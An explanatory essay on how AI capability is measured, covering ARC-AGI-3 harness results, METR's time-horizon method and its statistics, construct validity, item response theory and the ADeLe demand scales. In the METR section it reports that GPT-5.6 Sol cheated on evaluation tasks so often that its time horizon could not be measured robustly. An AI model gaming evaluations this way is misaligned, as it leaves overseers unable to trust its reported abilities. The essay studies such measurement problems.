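In the benchmark paper, ARC Prize argued that neither perception nor the format of the frames was holding models back. It cited tests of Opus 4.6 with and without a harness from Duke University. On a variant of tr87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on bp35 it scored 0.0% both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the frames well enough to win when someone supplied a suitable strategy, and that such strategies did not carry over to every new game.

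The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first doesn't quite follow, because the Duke harness also let the model run code on the record of earlier frames. Code can find the walls of a maze in a table of numbers, so the harness may have helped the model perceive the game as well as plan its moves.

Banwait argued in November 2026 that perception, not planning, was the main obstacle. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four versions:

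| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| A table of numbers | 200 to 300, without solving the level |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to write code | 6 |

The human baseline was about 10 actions. Each version had only one trial, and all four used the same easy level, but the gap between the results with numbers and with pictures is too large to dismiss. On a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone and succeeded in six actions after Banwait told it what the objects did and how the game worked. This result is weaker evidence about perception, because working out the rules is part of the test.

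Banwait also built a system that analyses each frame and describes the objects in it to a language model. It scored 16.53% on hidden contest games, compared with 1.21% for the first winner of an interim prize. Perception alone may not explain the improvement, because the two systems used different language models and Banwait's also had a new way to plan and carry out moves in code.

A comparison within his own system is more informative. The system scored 59.4% on the public games without the written description of each frame's layout and 63.5% with it, a small gain if perception was the main obstacle. Perhaps the code had already made up for much of the model's poor perception, but then the result applies only to this system and not to models in general.

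Memory was another likely obstacle. The Decoder reported that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI tested the model with its own harness, which kept that reasoning and summarised older parts of the record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model then solved all six levels of the game cd82. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it used standard conditions, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

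Standard conditions make comparisons between models fair, but comparisons with people can still be unfair. Someone playing a game remembers why they made their last move, and would probably do worse if they had to rely on a few notes. Astra's results suggest that this matters a great deal, since the adapter raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% without giving it any strategies for the games.

Harnesses that do more than preserve memory have also produced large gains. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, compared three harnesses on the public games, using the same models:

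| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

The same four set-ups scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with ARC Prize's basic harness. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, let the models keep notes and run code. In Schema, the model writes a small program that predicts what each action will do, then checks the program against everything that has happened so far. The model can use the program to search for a plan without making a move in the real game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it as soon as a prediction fails.

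Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full harness scored 72.9%, compared with 59.2% without the planning tools and 52.4% without the check after each move. In one game, the model without this check assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. This failure was not simply one of perception, because the model had seen the evidence but did not act on it.

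Zeng and colleagues concluded that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. One objection is that people designed Schema's cycle of prediction, testing and revision, so they deserve part of the credit. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason. It also warns that scores on the public games are easy to inflate, and has published a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

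Schema does not depend entirely on knowledge of these games, though. On DiG-bench, a separate test in which players discover hidden rules through text, it solved all 21 public games with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 19 for the basic harness.

The launch scores were good evidence of what models could do with a minimal interface, but they did little to show that models could not learn unfamiliar games. They also leave it unclear whether perception was the main obstacle, because the harnesses that raised scores often changed perception, memory and planning together. A better experiment would test one model on the same unseen games, presented as numbers and as pictures, with and without its earlier reasoning in each format. If pictures helped equally with and without that reasoning, Banwait's argument would be much stronger.

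### What parity in actions leaves out

Astra's result shows that a machine can work out unfamiliar games of this kind and finish them in fewer moves than the median person who finishes them. Actions are a good common unit because a move has the same effect in the game whoever makes it. Counting them is also useful when each attempt uses up scarce resources. A chemist with enough material for only 20 experiments would let a machine think for a week if it then needed only ten.

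But the score does not count anything that happens between moves. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and for a maze game Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements. The human participants didn't even have a scratch pad. ARC Prize did not allow such tools in the test that produced the 99.9% score, but Astra could still reason at length before each move without losing points.

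People also had different incentives. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so stopping to think used up time, while pressing a key to see what happened had almost no downside. Some of the 51.7% difference in actions may therefore reflect how people chose to play rather than how quickly they could learn. Researchers could measure this effect by paying a new group to use fewer actions.

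Machines can also cost more than people even when they need fewer moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. These are prices for a test session and for computing in September 2026, so the comparison could change quickly. The action score would not reflect that change.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later see it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, and it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games test a narrow range of human skills and have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas someone starting a new job often has to find out what counts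 as doing it well.

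## Human time as a measure of difficulty

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, which suits games but not most paid work. The research non-profit METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs, a unit people already use to plan their work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in that unit, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

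### How METR times a task

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One short task, picking the right file from a list, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

For most tasks longer than a minute, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual set-up added several seconds or more, which would greatly distort the measured time for a two-second task.

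Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. METR combines them with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, its length is

√(1 × 4) = 2 hours

while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Seven research tasks, from a set called RE-Bench, work differently. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

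Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out when measuring task length because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. But leaving them out can make a task look shorter than it is. If three people finish in two hours and three others give up after six, the recorded length is two hours. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

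If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. The original suite had 21 such tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of these lack a usable measured time. In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore take two hours, or more than a day.

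### From human hours to a success curve

Each agent tries each task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 1/2), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a rate of 50% means log odds of zero. The number of doublings between the two lengths is

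log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42

so each doubling of human time lowers the log odds by 1.39/3.42 ≈ 0.41. A one-minute task is about 8.17 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives log odds of about 3.31 and a success rate of

1 / (1 + e^(−3.31)) ≈ 96.5%

| Length of task for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
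| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is surprisingly flat. It implies that a model completing a third of 16-hour tasks fails 3 to 4% of one-minute tasks, such as looking up a simple fact.

A person's curve would probably look different, with near-perfect success on short tasks and a steep drop when a task needs more time than the person has. An engineer who can spend five hours debugging a program, for example, should hardly ever fail to look up a fact. Kwa and colleagues note that, on one natural reading, someone with eight hours to spend should have a time horizon of about eight hours. But when they applied their method to the people they had hired, the horizon was only about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up early.

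The point at which a model overtakes people depends heavily on the people's own success curve. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. The figure in the title comes from METR's existing human results. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition avoids this problem because it uses people only to measure how long each task is.

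Part of the flatness comes from the way METR fitted the curve. Until March 2026, a mistake in the calculation made every curve slightly too flat, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, so a model that does better on those tasks can get a lower 50% horizon. As a check, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

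### Is a longer task harder for a machine?

The time horizon depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. This is not true by definition, since a spreadsheet instantly adds up figures that would take a bookkeeper ten minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also mentions the reverse case, problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

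On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI models fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates, averaged over all models. But the tasks range from about a second to many hours, so human time could separate three-second tasks from eight-hour ones very well and still be of little use for telling whether a five-minute task or a 20-minute one is harder for a model.

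Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, and fitted flexible curves relating that difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

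How people spend their time may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So two tasks that both take ten minutes may contain very different amounts of actual work.

Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty for a given model. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of this length were a coin toss for GPT-5, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only

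2 × 0.5^6 ≈ 3%

of the time, not about two-thirds of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. For 83% of the pairs of a system and a task, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% if human time determined the chance of success and attempts were independent.

This affects how useful it is to try again. If each attempt were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Suppose instead that a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 50%, but three attempts raise it only to

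1/3 + 1/3 × 0.875 = 62.5%

A 50% horizon therefore reflects mostly which tasks a model can do, and much less luck on any one task. A user can't predict from human time which tasks those are.

Outside software, the relationship between human time and AI success can be much weaker. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR reported that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Human time may be a poor unit for such tasks, and anyone using it in a new field has to check the relationship again.

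### Whose time, and for what kind of work?

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's own software projects, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. This advice is reasonable, though it rests on only a handful of problems. By this measure, an eight-hour horizon is much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

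The number of hours a model gets can also depend on which tools people are allowed to use. METR let people use AI on the RE-Bench tasks, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, uses a typical AI researcher working without AI as its standard.

Another objection is that METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, which may have encouraged them to work slowly. If they did, the recorded times overstate how long the tasks take, and the models' horizons are overstated too. But METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, and Kwa and colleagues think their scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to better-paid tasks. Since some of these incentives favored slow work and others fast work, we can't tell from the recorded times whether people were too slow or too fast overall. Witkin,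 in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the benchmark's design is not good enough for the importance people attach to it.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no negotiation with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower.

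METR replies that progress was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. This is good evidence that messiness within this range did not stop progress, but weaker evidence about work messier than anything in the suite. METR accepts that its horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary jobs.

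Some tasks take people a long time without being hard. METR excludes some of these by not counting easily divided work as one long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, for example, is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. But a task can still count as long because people type slowly or have to look things up, which METR gives as reasons why agents are faster.

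Many of these objections affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would also halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, so such an error would shift the trend by only seven months. This reasoning fails if the errors grow with task length. METR acknowledges that if it has misjudged mainly its longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

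### Readings at the end of the scale

Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times. The rest have estimates, which probably err in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes long tasks look too short. But if someone picks the longest tasks from a list of rough estimates, many will be picked because their estimates were too high.

The new suite raised the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under three hours to about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered that estimate to seven hours and 11 minutes, mainly because it removed a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the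 horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR considers this correction very uncertain.

The 80% horizons are even less certain. METR's March analysis suggests that they are too low. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that they are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

By February 2026, METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. It added Claude Mythos Preview in May, together with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. R&D World gives the results:

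| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that leaving out the attempts with cheating also removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The choice among the three rules changes the result by a factor of more than 20, far more than the disputes about curves and pay do.

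Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos. The more recent *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon somewhere between eight minutes and an hour when it has to answer without a chain of thought. This estimate uses a different set of tasks, which Astra had also nearly saturated, so we can't compare it with METR's figures for agents that can reason and use tools for as long as a task allows.

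### Hours as a planning tool

People already use the horizon to plan. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI changes the economics of software, extends the trend to calculate when horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, and presents the dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

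A more modest use of human time is to rank tasks by difficulty. A manager with 50 self-contained programming jobs could estimate how long each would take a new contractor and try an AI agent on the shortest ones first. This assumes only that agents fail more often on longer jobs, on average. METR's data are good evidence for that, except for jobs that take between about two and 30 minutes. The manager shouldn't hand over every job below the 50% horizon, because the agent would fail at about half of the jobs near it. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

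The ranking of the models depends little on the hours of human time. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI system a unitless ability score. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The hours make the scale easier to understand, much as horsepower helped Watt's customers understand the power of his engines.

Human completion times don't describe how an AI system works. In METR's own software project, contractors and AI models both did much worse than the maintainers, but for different reasons. The contractors often had to look up tools they did not know, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project. One job was to add simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models did not complete it in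 30 attempts.

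## Describing what a system can do, ability by ability

A time horizon combines different weaknesses into one number. METR's contractors didn't know the tools, for example, while the models didn't grasp the wider project. An employer can usually learn more from a single exam score about a person than about an AI system, because abilities tend to go together in people. The bar exam, which lawyers must pass before they can practise, doesn't test whether a candidate notices that a client is leaving something out. It still predicts a lawyer's work to some extent, because someone who has learned that much law has usually picked up other skills too, and certainly knows that the cases cited in court must be real.

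In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that such results encourage misplaced trust. They note that a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. One incident can't show how often models invent cases. But an employer would hardly think to check whether a human candidate invents them, and the exam gives no reason to check a machine for this either.

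Psychologists call the ability or trait a test is meant to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. An exam can have good construct validity for people and little for machines, because its designers selected and weighted the questions using the answers of a particular group of people. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a machine such an exam to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They want researchers to stop giving AI systems human tests and develop tests for AI instead.

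Human intelligence tests have another weakness when developers use them on their own programs. Developers can work out the general solution to a test's puzzles themselves and write it into the program. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the example of ANALOGY, a program Evans wrote in the 1960s. Its score reflects Evans's insight into the puzzles more than any ability of the program to work them out.

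### When the same score means the same thing

A test can compare two groups fairly only if it measures the same thing in both. If two pupils are equally good at mathematics but only one knows cricket, that pupil is more likely to solve a mathematics problem about cricket batting averages. The problem therefore measures something different in countries where people play cricket than in countries where they don't.

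Psychologists call the property that this problem lacks measurement invariance. In symbols, it requires

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the answers, ξ is the trait, g is the group and F gives the probabilities of the different answers. In words, test takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to.

To check this, researchers often assume that each answer depends on the trait in a simple way:

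answer to item i = α_i + λ_i × trait + noise

The factor loading, λ_i, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and α_i is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Researchers estimate both numbers separately for each group and compare them. If "I am talkative" has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.1 in language models, a high answer is good evidence that a person is outgoing but almost no evidence that a model is. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings match across groups.

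Similar average scores on a test do not show that a model resembles people in what the test measures. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 6 − 4 = 2, so the model's sociability score is 3. In one large sample, people's averages on the five main personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. The model therefore looks like an ordinary person, though it would have answered 4 to any question. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do answer this way.

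This is strong evidence against reading a personality into such scores, but weaker evidence against using human tests at all. A chemistry exam can show whether a model can answer chemistry questions, even if the model finds the answers differently than a pupil would. Invariance is necessary when the tester claims that the model's score reflects the same underlying ability as a pupil's score, or expects it to predict everything a pupil's score predicts.

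Testing for invariance also requires a sample of each group, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. One could also treat a single model as a population, since it can answer in the voices of many different people. Sühr and colleagues leave this problem open, and it also applies to tests designed for AI.

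Even tests designed for AI often have poor construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found problems with how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers, and only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. If a benchmark's designers haven't said what they mean by "reasoning", nobody can check whether its questions measure it, even if the questions are good.

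### Ranking models against one another

A test of an ability also needs a scale, and something has to fix the levels of that scale. The easiest reference to obtain is the performance of other models. Designers of school exams have long used other pupils in the same way, with a method called item response theory. In a common version, the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

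where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. If a = 1 and b = 2, someone with an ability of 3 succeeds 73% of the time and someone with an ability of 1 succeeds 27% of the time. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit everyone's answers. An item counts as difficult if few of these test takers solved it, which makes this a norm-referenced scale, one that places a test taker relative to a population.

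Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, replacing P with a model's score on the benchmark. The index can compare a model that took only old benchmarks with one that took only new ones if enough other models link the two sets. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI had to choose reference points for the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 140 is halfway between them, but a hospital can't determine from that score whether the model can read a prescription.

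The formula also assumes that one number describes each test taker, which can hide large differences. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose that model A answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, while model B scores 70% and 90%. Over these two subjects together, the averages are

A: (1,763 × 0.9 + 303 × 0.5) / 2,066 ≈ 84%

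B: (1,763 × 0.7 + 303 × 0.9) / 2,066 ≈ 73%

If both subjects counted equally, B would lead 80% to 70%. Sühr and colleagues use the same two subjects to argue that a benchmark may not be invariant even between models, because extra training on legal questions would raise a model's score without making it more intelligent.

High correlations between benchmarks do not show what the benchmarks measure. If every model that does well on existing tests of "general intelligence" also does well on a new one, all the tests may just reflect how much computing power went into training. To support a claim about intelligence, researchers need a prediction that would probably fail if the claim were false.

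According to Sühr and colleagues, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can reliably rank models trained on the same data, though Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracies changed a great deal, but their order stayed largely the same. Researchers could therefore tell which method was better without knowing exactly how good it was.

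This defence is weaker for comparisons between people and models. Sühr and colleagues point out that rankings become unstable when the training data differ, and a person's experience is very different from a model's training data. A model that beats a group of people on one task may therefore lose to the same people on a closely related one. Developers also train leading models on different data, so even an index made only of models needs some caution. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving all the models the same extra training on the type of task before testing them, but they can't do this with people.

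### ADeLe: a scale based on what tasks demand

A criterion-referenced scale describes what a test taker can do, such as "can swim 100 metres", regardless of who else can do it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build such scales for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates what each test item demands, then finds how high the demands can go before a model fails. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

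The method starts with written descriptions of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The remaining two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have already appeared in books or online, and volume, which depends on how long the task would take a competent person. The method includes volume because a question with ten easy additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, although it needs no more skill at arithmetic. Each description has six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high), with three example items per level. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

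GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 demands. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests people can understand the levels, although five raters could share the same misunderstandings.

Next, the model answers the items. To measure its ability in the natural sciences, for example, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science knowledge, which makes other causes of failure less likely. They plot the share of correct answers at each level of demand and fit a curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 in the natural sciences.

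An ability of this kind should not change when the test gets harder. Llama answered 62% of the selected items correctly. If someone repeated all the level-5 items 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and its ability would still be 4.3. Adding stronger models to the comparison would not change this ability either, unlike one estimated with item response theory.

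Repeating this for every demand produces a capability profile of 18 numbers. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models that write out a chain of thought did better at logic, quantities and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is tentative because only about 300 items required that ability at all. The profiles are also less certain near the top of the scale. There were few items at level 5, and the best models solved many of them, so their estimated abilities sometimes exceeded the top of the scale. These estimates depend partly on an assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

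### Working through one item

One of the paper's examples is a logic puzzle. If all A are B, some B are C, no C is D, and every D is E, what follows about A and E? Nothing does, as we can see by replacing the letters. All dachshunds are dogs, some dogs are black, nothing black is a snowball, and every snowball is made of ice. No dachshund is made of ice. If we replace "made of ice" with "a physical object", the four premises are still true, but every dachshund is a physical object.

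Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for the logic in this puzzle and level 0 for modelling other minds. Suppose that a model has a logic ability of 3.2 and that logic is the only demand near its limit. If each level changes the log odds of success by 1.5, its chance of solving the puzzle is

1 / (1 + e^(1.5 × (4 − 3.2))) ≈ 23%

With a logic ability of 4.8, the model would have about a 77% chance of solving the puzzle. Raising its ability to model other minds would make no difference, since the puzzle doesn't require it. Unlike an average score, a profile can therefore explain a failure as well as predict one.

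For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues did not compare profiles with demands in this way. They trained a small statistical program for each model, which learned from the model's past results how the demand levels and the chance of guessing affect success. They measured how well it predicted with a score called AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen item that the model solves above one that it fails. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages for the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

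| Items to predict | From demand levels | From a fine-tuned Llama model | From a summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where users most need predictions. But prediction scores still dropped sharply on these benchmarks for some reasoning models. The score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the large drop to a shortage of very difficult items, which is plausible but would need a harder set of items to confirm.

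Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

The ratings also help testers check construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A set of civil service exam questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also requires a good deal of several other abilities, so a low score may have little to do with logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests' demands differ so much. A tester who knew each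 item's demands could select items with high demands on logic and low demands on everything else.

### Levels that refer to the world's population

People do play a part in ADeLe's levels. Zhou and colleagues wanted level 3 in logic to be about as hard to reach as level 3 in chemistry, so they needed something to compare the two. They used a rule of thumb about how many people could solve an item, but they didn't test any people to set the levels. Romero and colleagues tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. If p is the share of the world's population that would solve an item, its level is

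level = −log_B(p)

where B, the base, is the factor by which the number of successful people shrinks from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. The scale still describes what a task demands, but human success marks its levels, much as horses marked Watt's scale of power.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started with tests that many people had already taken. One item comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It gives the formula n/P = 140 for Bernard's walk, where n is his steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. His steps are 0.80 metres long, so he takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute and walks 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the pupils got it right. The researchers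 gave a language model the question and this percentage, and used it to estimate the success rate for everyone in the world. The estimate had to allow for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after they leave school. If the estimate were 8%, for instance, the item's level with B = 10 would be −log₁₀(0.08) ≈ 1.1.

Romero and colleagues then compared these estimates with the ADeLe levels of the same items and calculated a base for each group of abilities. The bases differed widely:

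| Ability | Base B | Level 3 from the base alone | Level 3 from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 person in 33,000 | About 1 in 2,800 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | About 1 in 270 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | About 1 in 15 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 56 |

The third column is B³, which assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0. The lines Romero and colleagues fitted to their data don't make this assumption. For knowledge, the line gives a difficulty of 0.71 × 3 + 0.80 = 2.93 at level 3. They define difficulty as 0.5 − log₁₀(p), so p is 10^(−2.43), or about 1 in 270. Someone who says that a model has reached "level 3" should therefore state which version of the scale they mean, because for spatial reasoning, half of humanity could do the same under one version and fewer than one person in 50 under the other.

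Either way, the differences between abilities are large enough to matter. On the original ADeLe scales, a model at level 3 in both knowledge and volume looks equally good at both, but by these estimates far fewer people could match it in volume. The base alone would imply that about one person in 34 million reaches level 5 in volume, which is too rare to check with an ordinary sample.

### Can a language model estimate what people can do?

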